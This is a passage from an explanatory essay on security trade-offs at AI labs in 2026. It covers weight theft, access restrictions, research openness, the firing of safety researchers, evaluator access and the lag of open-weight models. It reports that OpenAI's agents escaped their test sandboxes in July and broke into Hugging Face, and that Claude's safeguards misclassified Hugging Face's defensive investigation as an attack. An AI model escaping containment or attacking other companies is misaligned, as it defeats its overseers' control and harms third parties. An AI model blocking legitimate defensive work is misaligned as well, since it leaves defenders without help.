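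Their complaints went beyond the code repository that many employees could read. OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which it tests models. Employees often modified those tools, and the company didn't always check the changes for security. The complaint about internal tools looks the most serious in hindsight, because OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes in July.

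OpenAI replied that it has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It said its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job". In the reply as Reuters reports it, OpenAI doesn't dispute that employees gave the warnings. But Reuters' sources are anonymous, and people who felt ignored are more likely to talk to a reporter than people who were satisfied.

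The New York Times had better evidence, because its reporters saw the messages in which two employees warned executives months before the July break-in. According to its investigation, which DT Next reprinted, the employees worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives put the release schedule first, and the employees say OpenAI added no new protections. OpenAI now considers that kind of monitoring worth about a fifth more computing on the work it covers. A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously but recognises "a need to move faster" on security.

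Will DePue, who resigned as an OpenAI researcher in April 2026, thinks competition means AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries.

A simple calculation shows why a company might reason this way. Suppose it is six months ahead of its rivals and would lose that whole lead if a rival got its weights. A security measure that delays its work by a month is then worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of theft by more than one in six, or about 17 percentage points. A measure that delays work by a week needs to cut the chance by only about 4 points. But this calculation includes only the company's lead. A stolen model can also harm people who have no stake in the race, so the company will tend to do less to protect its weights than would be best for everyone.

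DePue's claim is too strong as a description of what companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up some speed in 2026. The best evidence against his claim is that Anthropic did much of its security work before the July incidents. OpenAI's case is weaker evidence because it mostly acted after its agents had attacked another company, and its framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical level.

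Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped developing new models. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Competition may make companies reluctant both to slow down and to admit that they have.

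### Cheap measures and expensive ones

Removing a permission that nobody has used for months takes the security team a few hours and doesn't change anyone's work. Anyone who needs it back can ask. Deleting forgotten tokens takes only slightly more effort, and a hardware key adds a few seconds to each login. Retiring an old service is riskier than these changes because it may cause an outage.

OpenAI's security sprint suggests that many repairs cause little disruption, since the company closed dozens of pressing issues on the first day and had to undo very few repairs. But OpenAI told the people involved that the sprint took precedence over everything except critical business operations. Finding and fixing so many issues at once took people away from other work, even though each repair may have caused little disruption.

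Other measures change how people do research, and they make daily work harder for as long as they last. Researchers may have to send code to a server that returns only a small amount of data, instead of opening a model's weights directly. Agents that could once install any software they needed may have to work offline with what the company has copied in advance. A team may be able to read only its own code instead of everyone's.

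A company can tell the two kinds of measures apart by checking whether anybody was using the access it wants to remove. If nobody was, competition is a weak reason for keeping it. The objections to tighter access apply mainly to the expensive measures.

### Slower research and a less open culture

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because it can lead to breakthroughs. Many AI researchers come from universities, where people are used to discussing unfinished work. If a company keeps its teams from sharing results, one team may spend weeks on an experiment that has already failed for another, and people who dislike secrecy may go to a competitor.

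Restrictions on who may work at a company could do even more harm. Policy researchers have warned that excluding foreigners would considerably slow American AI progress, according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and had to work out how to handle the risks they brought.

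Protecting weights needn't interfere with much of this. Most researchers can discuss ideas, read each other's results and run the model without being able to copy its weights. The objection is much stronger against restrictions on code and ideas, which researchers need to share.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced a similar choice. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each scientist to know only what their own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, persuaded him to let scientists there discuss one another's work at regular meetings. This openness inside the guarded site probably helped the research, and the laboratory tested a bomb a little over two years after it opened. But it also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there who gave the Soviet Union details of the design.

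Weak security slows research too. OpenAI had to pause research workloads after the July break-in, and Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calling the changes to the company's processes very painful. Some of that pain came from making the changes all at once. Isolating workloads gradually over the previous year would have required much of the same engineering but might have avoided the sudden stop.

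### Problems that fewer people can see

A rule that keeps secrets from spies can also keep them from people who would notice a problem. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. Security staff examined their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher.

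Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it does not fire people for raising safety concerns. It also claims to have found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their open letter, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

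Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what the three disclosed. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with an ordinary wish for privacy. Either way, the firings may discourage others from sharing information. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi expects less trust and less open speech whatever happened. Employees who don't know what they may share will probably tell outside evaluators less than the company would have allowed.

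The public depends on such people because it has few other ways to learn what happens inside these companies. Under California's SB 53, the largest developers have to report regularly to the state on the risks of using their models internally. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, legislators dropped a requirement to publish these reports after companies opposed it. The warnings that OpenAI's executives dismissed became public only because employees without permission to speak showed messages to the New York Times. A company that logs who opens each document could identify such employees as easily as it identifies a spy.

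Whistleblowers and most evaluators need test results, incident records and the freedom to talk about them, but they don't need to copy weights. A company can meet those needs while keeping the weights on a handful of machines. Least privilege gives people the access their tasks require, which may be a lot for a safety researcher. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads to the new secure environments first so that those researchers would wait less than others.

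Formal access also protects both sides better than private messages do. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and internal systems. Anthropic's employees should share information with METR, except in categories the company considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures.

That exception is the weak point in this reply. The three researchers at OpenAI were worried about designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control, and if OpenAI made the same exception, an evaluator couldn't examine those designs. A company could let one or two evaluators study a design on its premises, without taking copies, and publish only whether it makes the model harder to monitor. Someone other than the company should decide what to redact, because METR says OpenAI redacted some of what METR wanted to publish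 after its earlier work there.

Tighter security can also interrupt outside testing. Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents, and resumed them once its partners had adopted new rules. The pause was reasonable because the tests had caused the incidents, but while it lasted, fewer outsiders could find out what the models could do.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

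A company may seem to gain little by strictly guarding its model if anyone can soon download one that is nearly as good. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In December 2025, AISI estimated the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates predate the current models, so the gap may have changed.

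An average also hides large differences between skills. According to CBS News, Moonshot AI says its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. To estimate how much a thief would gain, a company should therefore compare the models on the dangerous skill itself.

For hacking, the best recent indication may be Brockman's forecast in September 2026 that many models would be able to break into a company's production systems, perhaps within six months. That would be about eight months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's. He gave no separate date for open-weight models, and OpenAI benefits commercially if defenders believe they need its products quickly.

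A thief's lead can be longer than these estimates suggest, because they are usually measured from a model's public release. One OpenAI model made headlines in May 2026 for its mathematics and was still unreleased in late July. Someone who stole it in May would have been at least two months ahead of OpenAI's customers, and further ahead of anyone waiting for an open-weight equivalent.

Keeping a model from being stolen for a few months matters a lot if the model can find flaws that nobody has repaired yet. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and its developer first gives it only to the people who maintain that software. If they repair 30% of the remaining flaws each month, 118 will be left when an open-weight model catches up after six months. Someone who steals the model after one month would find 700, nearly six times as many.

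The real difference could be smaller, since many organisations take months to install a fix, and until then their systems are vulnerable both to the thief and to anyone using the open-weight model. The difference also depends on the maintainers getting access early. If a developer gave no one access to its model, it would delay attackers without helping anyone prepare.

Theft also differs from open release in that it gives the model to the thief but not to defenders, who may not even know that they should prepare. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July break-in because Claude's safeguards had misclassified its work as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter that month arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'.

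Some of the other reasons for limiting access don't depend on how far open-weight models lag behind. A person's medical file is just as sensitive after an open-weight model catches up, and tampering with a model that millions of people use is still dangerous even if another model is equally good.

How tightly a company should restrict access therefore depends on what the model can do and how soon others will be able to do the same. If a model is only slightly better at office work, a few months' lead hardly justifies isolating the researchers who study it. The same lead probably does justify isolating them for Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for hacking, provided the restrictions would stop a likely thief. Companies could review the most burdensome restrictions on each model every few months and lift some of them once open-weight models can do the same damage.
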